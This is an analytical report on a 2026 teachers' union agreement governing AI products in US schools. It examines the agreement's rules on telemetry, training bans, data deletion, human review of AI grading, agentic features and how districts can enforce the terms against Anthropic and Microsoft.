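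### Telemetry and product improvements

Anthropic may use telemetry for "product improvements", but may not use it "directly or indirectly" for generative-model training. For example, if the logs show that half of all teachers abandon the worksheet tool at the same menu, Anthropic may redesign the menu. But it may not reward Claude during training based on which replies teachers accepted, even if it removes every user ID from the records.

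A decision about what to train on is harder to classify. Telemetry might show that teachers ask Claude to redo worksheets on fractions far more often than other worksheets. Anthropic could then buy fractions exercises from a publisher and train its next model on them. No school data would enter the training set, but Anthropic would have used telemetry to decide what the model learned. The agreement seems to forbid this with the word "indirectly". But engineers who have seen the figures would find it hard to forget that Claude is bad at fractions, and most people would call fixing that a product improvement.

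The training rules are looser for models that do not generate text. Principle 1 forbids training any AI model on Covered Data, but this does not include telemetry, and the telemetry clause's training ban covers only generative models. Anthropic could therefore train a small model on telemetry to predict when its servers will be busiest. A model that predicts which teaching skill a user will want next is less clearly allowed, because the clause also forbids using telemetry for "behavioral inference", which the Standard does not define.

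Principle 1 adds to the uncertainty by stating that de-identified data "may be used for Telemetry Data". The better reading is that removing names from prompts does not turn them into telemetry, though a company might argue that it does. Telemetry must be technical or operational, and an essay in a prompt is neither. A label that software could attach to each conversation, such as "reading, grade 4, dyslexia", is harder to classify. It shows how teachers use the product, as a count of clicks does, but it comes from the content of their prompts.

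Schools are unlikely to detect a violation. They can inspect their own chats and settings, but not Anthropic's internal datasets. Even a full export may omit telemetry that Anthropic cannot reasonably link to a user or account, if it discloses the omission and explains why. The records required for the safety exception do not cover telemetry, and the annual statement on training refers only to Covered Data. A violation would most likely come to light through an employee, a lawsuit or an unusually thorough audit.

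Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* does not mention this distinction in its summary of Principle 3, which rules out using customers' data for product development. The summary is correct for Covered Data, but a school administrator could easily conclude from it that the company learns nothing from how teachers use the product.

#### The risk of re-identification

Sparks raised a more basic objection in Education Week, that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. In her example of the family holiday in Maine, the clues came from a pupil's essay and a teacher's prompt. Both are Covered Data, and the company may not train on them even after de-identification, so the Standard largely resolves her objection with respect to training.

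The objection is stronger for telemetry, which the company may link to a particular school for purposes such as debugging. In a rural school with one special-education teacher, a record that someone used a dyslexia template on Tuesday identifies her, and perhaps a single pupil. Such a record does not meet the definition of telemetry, because people can reasonably link it to a person. But the company decides whether a record meets the definition, and the Standard does not require anyone else to check that decision.

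Sparks mentions studies in which AI models compared background facts and writing styles, and these studies support the claim that re-identification is possible. But her article does not name the studies or give their success rates, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often re-identification would work on school telemetry.

### Limits on collection

Principle 2 lets the company collect only data that are strictly necessary to deliver the product. These may include a pupil's class, assigned teacher or approximate location, if the product needs them. The principle also lists "prohibited practices", such as keystroke logging, biometric data collection and long-term profiling. These bans are not absolute, because a school can permit any of the practices in writing.

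Most of the list has little effect on a product without student accounts, but long-term profiling could matter. A teacher who has Claude Cowork review exit tickets every afternoon might also ask it to keep a running note on what each pupil finds difficult. By June she would have a profile of every child covering most of the school year.

Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026) allows the company to create a student profile if the customer directs it to. The Standard requires the school's explicit written approval for this, so a teacher's instruction to Claude would not be enough. Anthropic could reply that the teacher is creating the profile herself, using its software. The Standard does not settle which of them is responsible.

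Before activating a feature that is likely to increase risks to students, the company must also complete a privacy impact assessment, which reviews how the feature uses data and what could go wrong. New types of data, new agentic powers and significant changes to storage may all require an assessment. The company follows its own standard procedure and shares the relevant documents only on request and in confidence.

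If the company acts only as a processor, Principle 2 makes the school responsible for getting any parental consent the law requires for children under 13. This matters more for Microsoft, which supplies tools that students use themselves.

### Ownership and export

Under Principle 3, Covered Data belongs "exclusively to the EDU Customer and its students". Anthropic may share the data only to provide the service, comply with the law or protect minors. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising, research or product development.

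That sentence on ownership leaves out teachers. Because Covered Data includes their prompts and lesson plans, the sentence, read literally, would give the school ownership of its employees' work. This is odd for a contract negotiated by a teachers' union, especially since Weingarten's May programme had called for protecting intellectual property. The drafters probably wanted only to stop AI companies from claiming ownership, leaving disputes between teachers and employers to labour contracts and copyright law.

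Who owns a teacher's outputs may also depend on the type of account. Anthropic tells teachers on its help page, "You own your Outputs", but under the K-12 terms the customer owns them. The customer may be the teacher in an individual account, but is the district in a district account.

A school can export its data at any time, for free, in common formats such as CSV or PDF. When the Standard ends, the company must allow at least 30 more days for exports before it deletes the data. But Anthropic's data processing agreement requires deletion within 30 days after the school's contract ends. If the Standard and the contract both ended on 1 March 2027, Anthropic could satisfy both rules only by deleting the data around 31 March. A district would be wise to export its files well before then.

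### Memory files

A memory file is anything the product saves about a user between sessions, such as preferences or summaries of earlier conversations. The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft requires the company to let users see what the product has stored about them, erase it permanently and switch memory off without losing access to the service. The company may use a memory file only to serve the user it is about.

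These rights work best when the person described is also the person using the product. If Claude remembers that a teacher has a pupil with dyslexia in her third-period class, the teacher's memory file contains information about the pupil. The Standard gives the pupil a right to see and erase it "where applicable", and lets the parents of younger students act through the school. But the family would first have to know that the file exists, and a pupil without a Claude account can't look for it in the product.

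Under Principle 2, schools should disable persistent memory unless their own retention rules, or equally protective ones, apply to it. But Principle 5 states that the Standard imposes no obligations on schools, so a district that leaves such memory on probably breaks no contract with Anthropic, though it may still violate its own policy or the law.

### Storage and deletion

Principle 3 requires the company to keep Covered Data in the European Union or North America. A school can find out which region holds its data, but the clause does not clearly give the school a right to choose the region.

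The Standard requires administrative tools that give districts the control over storage and deletion described in the unions' summary, but it makes exceptions for legal duties, the preservation of evidence and safety.

If a district requests deletion on 1 March 2027, the company has until 28 August 2027, 180 days later, to remove the data from its active systems. Backup copies may also last up to 180 days, but the text does not state when that period begins. If it begins with the request, it also ends on 28 August. If it begins only when the company deletes the active copy, the last backup could remain until 24 February 2028, almost a year after the request.

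Under Anthropic's usual 30-day limit, a deleted chat would be cleared much sooner, by 31 March 2027. The Standard adds a firm outer limit to the vague "reasonable time period" in the company's data processing agreement, but it risks making 180 days look reasonable. A district could avoid this by writing the 30-day limit into its contract.

The agreement's limit on backups is more clearly an improvement over the K-12 terms, which require Anthropic to destroy confidential information promptly on request but exempt automated backups for as long as they exist.

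The Standard is less precise about data that nobody asks to delete. Principle 10 forbids the company to keep data longer than the service requires and refers to a maximum period in Principle 3, but Principle 3 sets a deadline only for deletions that a school has started. So a forgotten chat could remain in an active account for years unless the district has chosen an automatic limit. The Academy intends to delete prompts and replies in its own account at the end of each session, unless it has chosen to keep them for a specific educational purpose. A district could choose the same setting, but teachers would then lose chats they want to return to.

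#### Breaches after the contract ends

Principles 9 and 10 give different periods for reporting a breach after termination. Under Principle 9, the duty lasts as long as the company or one of its subprocessors holds or can access the school's data. Under Principle 10, it lasts for two years or until the company no longer holds the data, whichever comes first.

The difference matters if Anthropic keeps data for more than two years after a district leaves. For example, a district might leave on 1 March 2027 while Anthropic keeps a record that its classifier flagged a pupil's essay. If hackers stole that record on 1 June 2029, Principle 9 would require Anthropic to tell the district, but the duty under Principle 10 would have expired three months earlier. The Standard does not rank the two clauses, but its guiding principle, "When in doubt, protect the students, families, and educators", supports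 the longer period.

Neither clause clearly requires a company to report a theft it discovers when it no longer holds the data, although state law might. For example, hackers could copy a school's data shortly before the company deletes it, and the company might not notice until months later. Sparks's summary in Education Week describes a permanent responsibility to alert customers, which is more than either clause provides.

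### What the Standard adds to Anthropic's earlier terms

Anthropic's school contract already banned training on prompts and replies, so the Standard mainly adds rules about information around the conversation and what happens to it later. The table compares the Standard with the K-12 terms and data processing agreement that Anthropic had published by 20 November 2026.

| Subject | Anthropic's school contract | The Standard |
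|---|---|---|
| Training on prompts and replies | Banned | Banned, except for safety systems |
| Training on logs that identify a user | No explicit ban | Banned, with the same exception |
| Synthetic data made from chats | No explicit ban | Banned |
| Training after the contract ends | No explicit rule | Permanent ban |
| Memory files | No specific rule | Rights to see, erase and switch off |
| Storage region | No limit | European Union or North America |
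| Deletion from an active account | "Reasonable time period" | 180 days |
| Backups after a deletion request | No fixed limit | 180 days |
| Notice of a breach | Within 48 hours | Within 72 hours, including suspected breaches |

The rule on logs is new because Anthropic's older training ban covers only what users submit and what Claude replies, not records of when a teacher logged in and which tools she opened. The Standard protects those records if they can be used to identify her.

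The permanent ban is a smaller change than it appears, because the K-12 terms already gave districts a good argument against training on their data after termination. With the Standard, districts no longer need to rely on that argument. The K-12 terms do not list the training ban among the sections that survive termination, but they preserve any provision that must survive to serve its purpose. Their confidentiality rules, which cover customers' prompts and replies, also survive.

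Anthropic's 48-hour deadline for breach notice is shorter than the Standard's 72 hours, but it starts when the company becomes aware of a breach. The Standard also covers breaches that the company reasonably suspects. A district with both sets of terms should be able to insist on whichever notice is due first.

Anthropic revised its data processing agreement sometime between 14 July, when the first version took effect, and 20 November. The revision added a rule on deleting data from active accounts, explicit bans on targeted advertising and marketing, and a limit on student profiles. It also states that Anthropic collects no data directly from students, and it lists special-education and disciplinary records among the information a school might submit.

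The revised text has no effective date, so it is unclear whether the changes are connected to the unions' agreement. They may date from 28 August, when Anthropic opened the district version and its *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) took effect. Several of the additions address questions that a school district's lawyers would ask. Anthropic could also have made the changes during the final negotiations with the AFT, but there is no evidence of a revision in November. The revised agreement does not mention the Standard.

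## What the agreement says about teachers' authority and AI safety

Principles 4, 7, 8 and 9 of the Standard cover human oversight, information for families, equity and changes to the product. They protect a teacher's authority mainly against the AI company. Most of the new powers go to district administrators, and a teacher who disagrees with her district gains very little. As with most of the data rules, the wording comes from Microsoft's copy of the agreement.

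### Human review

Principle 4 states that AI tools "do not replace human judgment". The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft bars covered AI systems from making decisions for educators and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval".

The words "allowing for" mean that the company must build the product so that a person can check a decision, but nobody has to check it. Suppose an AI tool marks 30 vocabulary quizzes, shows the teacher each score beside the pupil's answers, and lets her change it. The company has complied even if she accepts all 30 scores without reading the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that companies cannot let AI make decisions "without a human reviewing them", which would mean that a person has to check.

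The company may also choose between review and prior approval, even for decisions that are hard to undo. A teacher can easily correct a wrong quiz score the next day, but a review the next day comes too late if an AI agent has already emailed a parent to say that their child cheated. The Standard also does not require a separate approval for each decision, so a company could argue that a district approved a whole category of decisions when it turned the feature on.

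The Standard does not define "meaningful". A sensible test would be whether the reviewer can see the pupil's work, has time to read it and can change the result. A screen with a column of scores and one "accept all" button would probably fail this test. The Academy could therefore cite the word to argue against designs that encourage teachers to approve everything.

Anthropic's K-12 terms leave the decision on review to the customer and require the customer to warn users to check factual claims independently. In an individual account, the teacher may be both the customer who must give this warning and the user who receives it. The Standard adds a duty for the company to make review possible, but the school still decides whether anyone does the review.

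### The five prohibited uses

Principle 4 also lists five uses of AI that it prohibits with "no exceptions":

- grading by AI alone, with no review by a person;
- automated decisions or recommendations on discipline that rely on an AI's reading of how a student or educator behaves;
- automated placement of students, whether in courses, in ability groups or through referral to special education;
- assessment of the emotions or psychology of students or educators;
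- surveillance that aims to predict what students or educators will do.

The clause only commits the Academy to teach in its courses that educators cannot use AI in these ways. It does not require Anthropic or Microsoft to block these uses.

Blocking would sometimes be impractical. If a teacher asks Claude to score 25 essays against a rubric, the software cannot detect whether she reads them before she enters the grades. A company could more easily refuse to build a dashboard that predicts which students will misbehave, but the list does not require it to.

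Even if the Academy reaches its target of training 400,000 educators, about nine in ten American teachers will have to learn the rules from someone else.

Only the item on grading mentions human review. The item on discipline covers recommendations as well as decisions, so a teacher apparently should not ask Claude whether a pupil's behaviour log justifies a detention, even if she intends to decide for herself.

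Ability grouping is the most awkward example, because Claude for Teachers includes a skill that adapts a lesson to pupils at different levels. A teacher who asks Claude to sort her class into three groups by test score is asking for ability grouping. If she checks the groups and moves some pupils, the decision is arguably no longer automated, but this is unclear from the list. Ability grouping appears between course selection and special education referrals, so the term is probably meant to cover placements that last a term or a year. The Academy's trainers will need a clear answer, because teachers routinely group pupils for a single lesson.

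The item on emotional assessment overlaps with Principle 2, which forbids the company from inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, without the school's written approval. A district could therefore authorise a company to do something the Academy tells teachers never to do. Only the Academy's instruction covers a teacher who pastes a pupil's diary entry into an AI tool and asks whether the pupil is depressed, because a diary entry is not biometric data.

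Anthropic could make the list of five uses binding on districts as well as teachers by adding it to its *Usage Policy*, though the Standard does not require this. The K-12 terms incorporate the policy, which sets prohibitions for all users and extra requirements for high-risk uses. Anthropic can suspend customers who violate it.

### When a district orders a prohibited use

The Academy teaches teachers that they cannot have Claude grade mid-term essays and then enter the marks without reading them, even if a principal tells them to because reports are due on Friday.

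Anthropic has not broken the Standard, because its product allowed the teacher to review the marks. The district has not broken it either, because Principle 5 places no obligations on school customers. The teacher is not a party to the contract and cannot enforce it.

Whether she may refuse depends on her employment contract, district policy and the law. In New York City, she could cite the schools chancellor's rule against using AI to grade. Elsewhere, a local union contract might help her. If the order concerned a special education placement, she could point out that federal law gives this decision to a team that includes the child's parents. In a district with no relevant rule, the list gives her a reasonable argument to make to the principal, but not a right to refuse.

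According to NJTODAY.NEWS, the unions claim that educators "remain in charge" of such decisions. The claim is therefore true in relation to the AI company, but not in relation to a district.

### Who gains authority

A teacher controls a lesson when she can accept, change or reject what the AI produces. An administrator controls the settings, such as which features staff may use. The company controls the product itself, including which features it builds and how it trains the model. The Standard distributes authority among them, the Academy and outside researchers as follows:

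| Clause | Who gains authority | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | The teacher, unless her district decides otherwise | Whether to accept an AI result |
| Five prohibited uses | The Academy | What to teach about acceptable use |
| Product switches | District administrators | Which products run, by grade, age and purpose |
| Agentic features | District administrators | Whether AI may act for users, and within what limits |
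| New features | District administrators | Whether to keep each feature on |
| Materials for families | The Academy, as an adviser | What changes to suggest to the company |
| Equity study | Independent researchers | Questions, methods and publication |

Principle 9 of the Standard gives teachers no vote on changes to AI products, although it begins, "Educators, not vendors, decide how AI Provider Educational Products evolve in classrooms." A company must provide notice and a way to manage the settings before activating features that collect new data, process data in new ways or take new actions on their own, or before activating material changes to how the AI operates. The district's administrators control those settings, and the company doesn't have to notify teachers.

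Principle 9 also does not require the company to get approval before switching on a new feature. The company can apparently do so after giving notice, provided that administrators can switch the feature off. If the notice goes to an administrator who has left, the feature may run for months before anyone in the district considers it.

The Standard also doesn't specify how many days' notice a district gets. Principle 9 just refers to the district's existing contract. The Academy's checklist for introducing a product mentions "required 30-day notices", which may be left over from an earlier draft. A district that wants 30 days should put the number in its contract.

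Under these rules, an administrator could turn off a tool that a teacher relies on or order the whole staff to use one she distrusts. Teachers with individual Claude for Teachers accounts have more freedom, but according to Anthropic's help page, those accounts lack the role and permission settings that districts receive.

### Safety duties

#### Companion features

Principle 4 bans companion-style features designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency, simulate friendship, encourage the disclosure of sensitive information or hold students' attention for longer than a task requires. Unlike the AFT's campaign demand, the ban has no age limit. It covers every user in a school, including teachers.

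However, whether the ban applies depends on what the company designed the feature to do. A tutor that asks about a pupil's dog every morning might count as simulated friendship, or the company might call it a friendly greeting. The Academy would probably need internal documents to prove the company's purpose. The ban also does not cover companion apps that teenagers download to their own phones, because these are not educational products under the Standard.

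#### Crisis protocols

The company must evaluate its protections against sexual content and content on self-harm, suicide, abuse and violence. This includes testing its crisis protocols. The Standard sets no pass mark and does not specify whom the software should alert, or how quickly. A company that tested its product carefully and found a weakness would have met the duty to evaluate, but not fixing it would be hard to reconcile with the principle of protecting students when in doubt.

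#### Wrong answers

A company may not intentionally run a system that generates content the company knows to be materially false or misleading. Ordinary mistakes do not break this rule if the company maintains reasonable safeguards and acts when it learns of a significant problem. A single wrong answer key would not violate the rule. But if hundreds of teachers reported that Claude kept reversing the signs in algebra problems and Anthropic did nothing, the Academy would have a case.

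The product must also warn users in age-appropriate language that its answers may be wrong, and must show them at the start of a session that they are dealing with AI. A pupil who receives an AI-written worksheet on paper sees neither notice, and the Standard does not require the teacher to add one.

#### Published documentation

The company must publish a plain-language document that explains how its educational products generate answers, summarises the data it used to train its models, and describes the products' known limitations and typical failures. It must update the document after any substantial change. It must also maintain public documentation, such as a model card, on what the products can do and how to oversee them.

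The more specific these documents are, the more useful they will be to teachers. A teacher already knows that "Claude can make mistakes", but she could use a table showing how often Claude misreads nine-year-olds' handwriting. The Standard does not require error rates in the public document, though Principle 8 does require "aggregated performance data" in the documentation that the company must give the Academy within 30 days of a request.

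#### Agentic features

A school must be able to switch off all agentic features for students. Features that take consequential actions for a student outside the company's own systems, such as submitting homework or buying something, must be off until an administrator enables them. Tools that detect bullying or self-harm may stay on, as long as they take such actions only with human review or school-approved controls.

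The Standard then requires the school's explicit approval, limited permissions, human oversight and complete audit logs for "any such capability". It is unclear whether this applies only to agents that students use. The sentence follows the rules for students, but the paragraph begins with actions taken "on behalf of a user", and other provisions mention students specifically when they mean only students. The broader reading fits the text better. Under the narrower one, the requirements would not cover Claude for Teachers, which has agents but no student users.

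### The exit tickets at 4 p.m.

Anthropic's example of a scheduled task shows how these rules work. A fifth-grade teacher might ask her 24 pupils to add one half and one third before they leave, then replace their names with numbers and put the answers in a folder. At 4 p.m. Claude Cowork would read the answers, find that seven pupils got two fifths because they added the tops and bottoms separately, and add ten minutes on common denominators to the next day's plan. It would also prepare three worksheets for pupils at different levels.

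Anthropic's launch post describes Claude doing this "while you drive home". According to Anthropic's help page on Cowork for organisations, scheduled tasks can run on the company's servers even when the teacher's laptop is closed. District accounts run on the Enterprise plan, where an owner must first enable this option.

#### The rules for the teacher

The product allows for human review because the lesson plan is a draft that the teacher can read before class. Anthropic has still complied with the agreement if she teaches from the plan without reading it first.

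To check the plan properly, the teacher would need to look at some of the pupils' answers as well. Claude might mark a pupil's answer of ten twelfths wrong because he did not simplify it to five sixths, and then give him a worksheet on a skill he has already mastered. The new plan would still look reasonable. Reading all 24 answers would take up much of the time she saved, but she could check the answers of the pupils who were given the easiest worksheet.

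The prohibition on automated grading applies if a teacher puts Claude's marks into the gradebook without reading them, but not if she uses the results only to plan. The three worksheets raise the question of ability grouping, but a teacher who hands them out for one lesson and decides who gets which is probably complying with the agreement.

Claude's changes to the plan also make the task agentic, because the definition covers any feature that can execute actions for a user. On the broader reading, the district must approve Cowork, limit which folders it can open, arrange human oversight and keep complete logs.

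Anthropic already provides much of what a district needs for the logs. Its *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes records of which files Cowork has read or changed and whether a person approved each action. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a tool, still in beta, that lets Enterprise customers retrieve the content of Cowork sessions. But a district still has to collect these records and assign someone to read them.

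Human oversight is harder to arrange for a task that runs when nobody is watching. Cowork users can approve actions manually or have them approved automatically. According to Anthropic's help page on Cowork settings, most new tasks on Enterprise plans start in manual mode, while automatic approval is becoming the default on Team plans, which individual teachers receive. The change of default does not affect scheduled tasks, so a district should check the setting for each one. If the 4 p.m. task needs manual approval, it will presumably wait until the teacher gets home. A reasonable compromise would let Claude save a draft automatically but require her approval before it sends anything to pupils or parents.

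#### The rules for students

Several protections have little effect here because the pupils never use Claude:

| Rule | Effect on the 4 p.m. task |
|---|---|
| Students' agentic features off by default | None, because the agent acts for a teacher |
| Stricter settings for children under 13 | Little, because the only user is an adult |
| Age-appropriate notices about errors | The teacher sees them, but her pupils do not |
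| Ban on companion features | Applies to the teacher, but the task does not involve one |
| Fairness testing | Useful, because Claude interprets pupils' work |
| Crisis protocols | Useful, because a pupil may disclose danger |

The last row could matter most. A pupil might ignore the fractions and write that he is afraid to go home. A teacher who looked quickly through the tickets before the bell might notice this before he left the building, and that check is a better safeguard than anything in the contract. If Claude reads the ticket first, at 4 p.m., the Standard does not specify whether the software must send her an urgent message, mention it in the next day's plan or do nothing beyond its normal safety checks. She would also have to match a number to a child.

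### Evidence on whether teachers check

Principle 4 relies on teachers to catch the AI's mistakes. The evidence that accompanied the launch of Claude for Teachers shows that many teachers use AI, but not how carefully they check its output. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Free ‘Claude for Teachers’ to Help US Educators* cites a Gallup survey that found 6 in 10 teachers had used AI tools during the 2024–25 school year. Regular users estimated that the tools saved them nearly six hours a week.

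That is more than an hour per school day, by the teachers' own estimate. AI may save them this time because it drafts faster than they do, or because they check its drafts less carefully than they would write their own. The Gallup figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and human review offers less protection if the second is right.

Anthropic's launch post says early evidence suggests that AI tools for teachers "can strengthen instructional practice and improve student outcomes", but gives no figures. The company and Learning Commons evaluated their teaching skills for rigour, fit with good teaching and ease of use in class. Such tests can show that Claude's plans are usually sound, but not whether a tired teacher will notice an unsound one.

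Experience probably matters too, since a teacher who has never planned a unit on fractions is less likely to notice problems in one.

The planned evaluation in Detroit could directly test how well teachers check lesson plans and marked work. Researchers could insert known errors and count how many teachers correct them before class. They could also compare new and experienced teachers, or see whether teachers check less after several months without an obvious mistake.

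### What families learn

Principle 7, "Meaningful Consent and Transparency for Families", requires the company to produce a plain-language guide to its products and answers to common questions within 90 days, which for Anthropic means by early 2027. The guide must explain what each important feature does, whether it is on by default and how administrators can control it. Despite its title, the principle creates no right to consent.

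The Academy can comment on the drafts, and the company must consider those comments in good faith. The company then publishes the materials, sends them to its school customers in the United States and offers webinars. The two sides review the materials every year.

Parents can learn from the guide what Claude for Teachers can do, but the Standard does not require anyone to tell them whether a teacher used it on their child's essay. They also cannot sue under this principle if the guide is wrong, because the materials are not promises to customers and only the Academy can complain about them, through the procedure for correcting breaches.

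If a parent asks Anthropic directly about her son's data, Anthropic will send her question back to the school. Principle 7 requires a company to run its own inquiry process for families only if it is a data controller, and Anthropic acts as a processor for schools. As a processor, it must help the school answer, and its data processing agreement sets a general target of 45 days for responding to a school's request for such help. If the teacher uses an individual account, Anthropic forwards the parent's request to the teacher or the district, so a question about whether the teacher mishandled the data may go to that same teacher.

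### Accessibility and fairness

Principle 8 requires companies to build accessibility into their products, including support for screen readers, keyboard navigation, captions, text-to-speech, dictation and translation for students learning English. Disabled teachers benefit most directly in the case of Claude for Teachers, since students do not log in to it.

Even if the app is accessible, students also need the worksheets that Claude produces to be accessible. A screen reader, for example, cannot read a diagram that has no text description. Anthropic said in August that it had made the student-facing materials from its teaching skills more accessible. Principle 8 does not clearly cover these materials, because it lists features of the product, not of what teachers make with it.

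The company must also test its tools with diverse groups of students. If a tool works materially worse for students of colour, disabled students or those learning English, the company must disclose the problem and present a plan to fix it before releasing the tool. It does not have to fix the problem before release.

This matters even though pupils don't use Claude for Teachers. A recent immigrant may understand fractions but explain her answer on an exit ticket in broken English. If Claude reviews the ticket and mistakes a language problem for a mathematical one, she gets the easiest worksheet. The teacher may catch this once, but if it happens every day, the pupil could fall behind, and no single plan would show why.

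Another rule in Principle 8 stops companies from selling individual students extra features within the same subscription. If students used AI themselves in class, this would prevent a family from buying their child a better AI tutor than her classmates have. The rule has little practical effect on a free product for teachers.

#### The independent equity study

Within 12 months, each company must also fund an independent, peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. The Academy or an independent academic institution selects the researchers, and the company may not choose or remove them. The researchers have complete control over the questions, methods, conclusions and publication. The company's own scientists can give advice but cannot delay or edit the results.

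These are strong protections for the researchers, but the Standard sets no minimum budget. A company could meet the literal requirement by paying for a small study of one subject in one grade. The Academy's only remedy here is to object through the procedure for correcting breaches, and no district or parent can enforce the requirement.

The Standard's privacy rules also make the study harder. The company may not use Covered Data for benchmarking, and it may not collect or infer pupils' race or disability for the study. Researchers therefore cannot simply take real Claude conversations and compare the results by group. They may use public or licensed datasets, privacy-protected aggregate findings, synthetic data or properly authorised research in schools.

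Researchers could take existing essays by pupils whose backgrounds are known, ask Claude to comment on them, and compare its comments with those of experienced teachers. This could show whether Claude is harsher on English learners, but not whether teachers notice and correct any bias. To find that out, researchers would need to observe classrooms with permission, which takes more time and money.

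If the 12 months run from the date of signing, Anthropic's deadline falls in October or November 2027. It is unclear whether the company must have the finished study by then or only have paid for it. Peer review alone can take many months, and the company may not hurry researchers who control their own publication. If the results arrive by early 2028, the Academy would still have time to use them before deciding that autumn whether to renew the agreement.

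## How the terms reach a school and how they can be enforced

A school district can enforce the Standard only if it asks Anthropic to add the terms to their contract, although the AFT has described the process as automatic. The district can then claim damages or ask a court to stop a violation. But on a free account, it can recover at most $100 in damages unless it negotiates a higher limit.

### Automatic or on request

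NJTODAY.NEWS reported, citing the AFT, that the Standard "automatically applies" to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. Modan also wrote that the terms would apply to existing agreements.

The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic requires the company to follow the ten principles only for customers that have opted in. The principles are available to any district "that desires the same principles to apply". Anthropic must create a simple way to request them and, after a request, "work diligently" to add them to that district's agreement. These clauses would have little purpose if the Standard applied automatically.

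Anthropic's K-12 terms do not mention the Standard, and they state that the parties' entire understanding consists of those terms and the documents they incorporate. A district that has accepted only those terms would therefore struggle to claim the Standard as part of its contract. For public districts, the August 2026 addendum requires both sides to agree in writing to any change in the customer's rights during a current order, so they would have to agree in writing to add the Standard.

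Anthropic could still make the AFT's claim true by announcing that it will treat every district as having opted in. The AFT may be relying on such a promise, but Anthropic's help page on data and terms does not contain one, even though it already gives the new end date for free access.

A district that never asked for the terms could also try to enforce the Academy's contract by arguing that it exists for the district's benefit. Courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a contract on that ground. The copy signed with Microsoft expressly rules this out for the family guide and the equity study, which might imply that outsiders can enforce the other terms. But under Principle 5, a district can enforce the protections "once" its own agreement incorporates them, so the argument would probably fail.

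Microsoft's signing caused the same confusion in September. A company may follow the Standard everywhere in practice, but if it stops, a district that never asked for the Standard's terms has nothing to enforce.

### What a district has to do

A district account comes with the K-12 terms and the data processing agreement, but not the Standard. To get the Standard, a district should send Anthropic a written request and obtain an amendment that both sides sign. Anthropic has until early 2027 to make the protections available. Districts may ask at any time after that, but the contract sets no deadline for completing these requests.

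The district can put equivalent protections into its data processing agreement, its licence or an addendum instead of adopting the 29-page text. The data processing agreement is the best place, because it prevails over the K-12 terms if the two conflict, and over the public-sector addendum on student data. It is also the document that Anthropic's audit clause lets a customer check, so an audit might not cover rules written elsewhere.

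A district could lose some of the Standard's protections when it renews. Under Anthropic's public-sector addendum, a district that renews or places a new order accepts any material changes Anthropic has made to its terms in the meantime. Many districts may have to place a new order when free access ends in July 2028. A district should therefore write into the amendment that the Standard's protections continue after renewal.

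### The Academy's remedies

Suppose teachers in a participating district paste 500 pupils' essays into Claude, and an employee reveals in March 2027 that Anthropic tested a new model on them. The training ban forbids such testing. The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft shows what the Academy could do under Principle 5, though Anthropic's wording may differ in places.

The Academy would first notify Anthropic in writing, and the two sides would have to discuss in good faith how to correct the breach. Anthropic must correct it within a period that is "reasonable under the circumstances", with no maximum number of days. The Academy may not remove Anthropic from the Standard merely because the correction is unfinished, as long as Anthropic is working on it diligently.

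There could be a long argument about what counts as a remedy. Anthropic could delete the 500 essays in an afternoon, but its engineers may already have used the test results to decide how to change the model. Gioino reported that Microsoft must fix security issues within a set deadline. This applies to weaknesses that outside testers find in Microsoft's defences, which it must fix within 30 days if they are serious and 90 days if they are moderate, but there is no set deadline for fixing breaches of the ten principles.

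If the two sides disagree about whether there was a breach, how long the correction should take or whether it is good enough, senior representatives must consult before the Academy can act. The Standard provides no mediator and no time limit for these talks.

If a material or repeated breach remains unresolved, the Academy or the AFT may revoke the company's participation. The company can prevent this by offering a different measure that protects schools at least as well. Failing to supply a required document or evaluation also counts as a material breach, for which the Academy may pause its own use of the product after the same procedure.

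After revocation, Anthropic would have to stop presenting itself as a participant, but its promises in districts' contracts would continue. The Academy and the AFT could announce the revocation and describe the reason in general terms. They would normally have to give Anthropic five business days to comment on the draft. The announcement would have to be accurate and could not disclose confidential information or present a disputed matter as settled. Anthropic would also have to publish it on its trust page, a public web page on security and compliance.

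In an emergency, the Academy, the AFT or a district with the right to do so can skip these steps and ask a court for an immediate order. The listed grounds include prohibited AI training, unlawful disclosure of data and a material threat to students' safety. In the example, a judge could order Anthropic to stop using the essays. The Academy would need evidence first, and the employee is an important source of it.

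The Academy may also claim actual damages, but these would be hard to prove because the essays came from a district's pupils and the Academy lost no money. The Standard sets no fixed penalty for a breach, so the Academy's main leverage over Anthropic is a court order or bad publicity.

#### Claims against the Academy and the AFT

Principle 5 also requires the company to defend the Academy and the AFT if a district or one of its users sues them over harm arising directly from an educational product. The company must pay any damages that a court awards and any settlement that the company has approved. The clause does not name the UFT, and it does not cover districts or teachers.

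In return, the company controls the defence and any settlement. This could put the Academy in an awkward position if a district sued both it and Anthropic over a leak while the Academy was deciding whether to revoke Anthropic's participation. Anthropic would then direct the Academy's defence, and would have little reason to let the Academy admit that the product was at fault.

### A district's remedies

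Once the protections are in its contract, a district can use the contract's remedies. The Standard mentions ending the agreement over a material breach and seeking damages.

Under Anthropic's K-12 terms, either side can end the contract if the other does not correct a material breach within 30 days of notice. This gives districts a definite deadline, which the Academy lacks. But ending the contract is a weak remedy when the product is free, because Anthropic loses no revenue and the district could have stopped using the product anyway.

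#### Arbitration

A district that wants damages must first send Anthropic a notice of the dispute and allow 45 days for an informal settlement. After that, a single arbitrator in San Francisco decides the claim under the rules of Judicial Arbitration and Mediation Services, a private company. Customers give up the right to a jury trial. They also give up the right to join a class action, so if the 500 essays had come from 50 districts, each district would have to bring its own case.

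The K-12 terms do not prevent either side from seeking "equitable relief", which includes court orders to do or stop doing something. A district could therefore skip arbitration and ask a judge to stop prohibited training.

#### The limit on damages

The K-12 terms limit each side's liability to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A district on the free plan has paid nothing, so the limit is $100 for the whole district, or 20 cents a place if it has the initial 500 places.

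If hackers steal the records of 8,000 pupils from Anthropic, the data processing agreement makes the district responsible for notifying the people affected. At a dollar a letter, the district would spend $8,000 and could recover at most $100. The terms also exclude any recovery for indirect losses, such as lost data.

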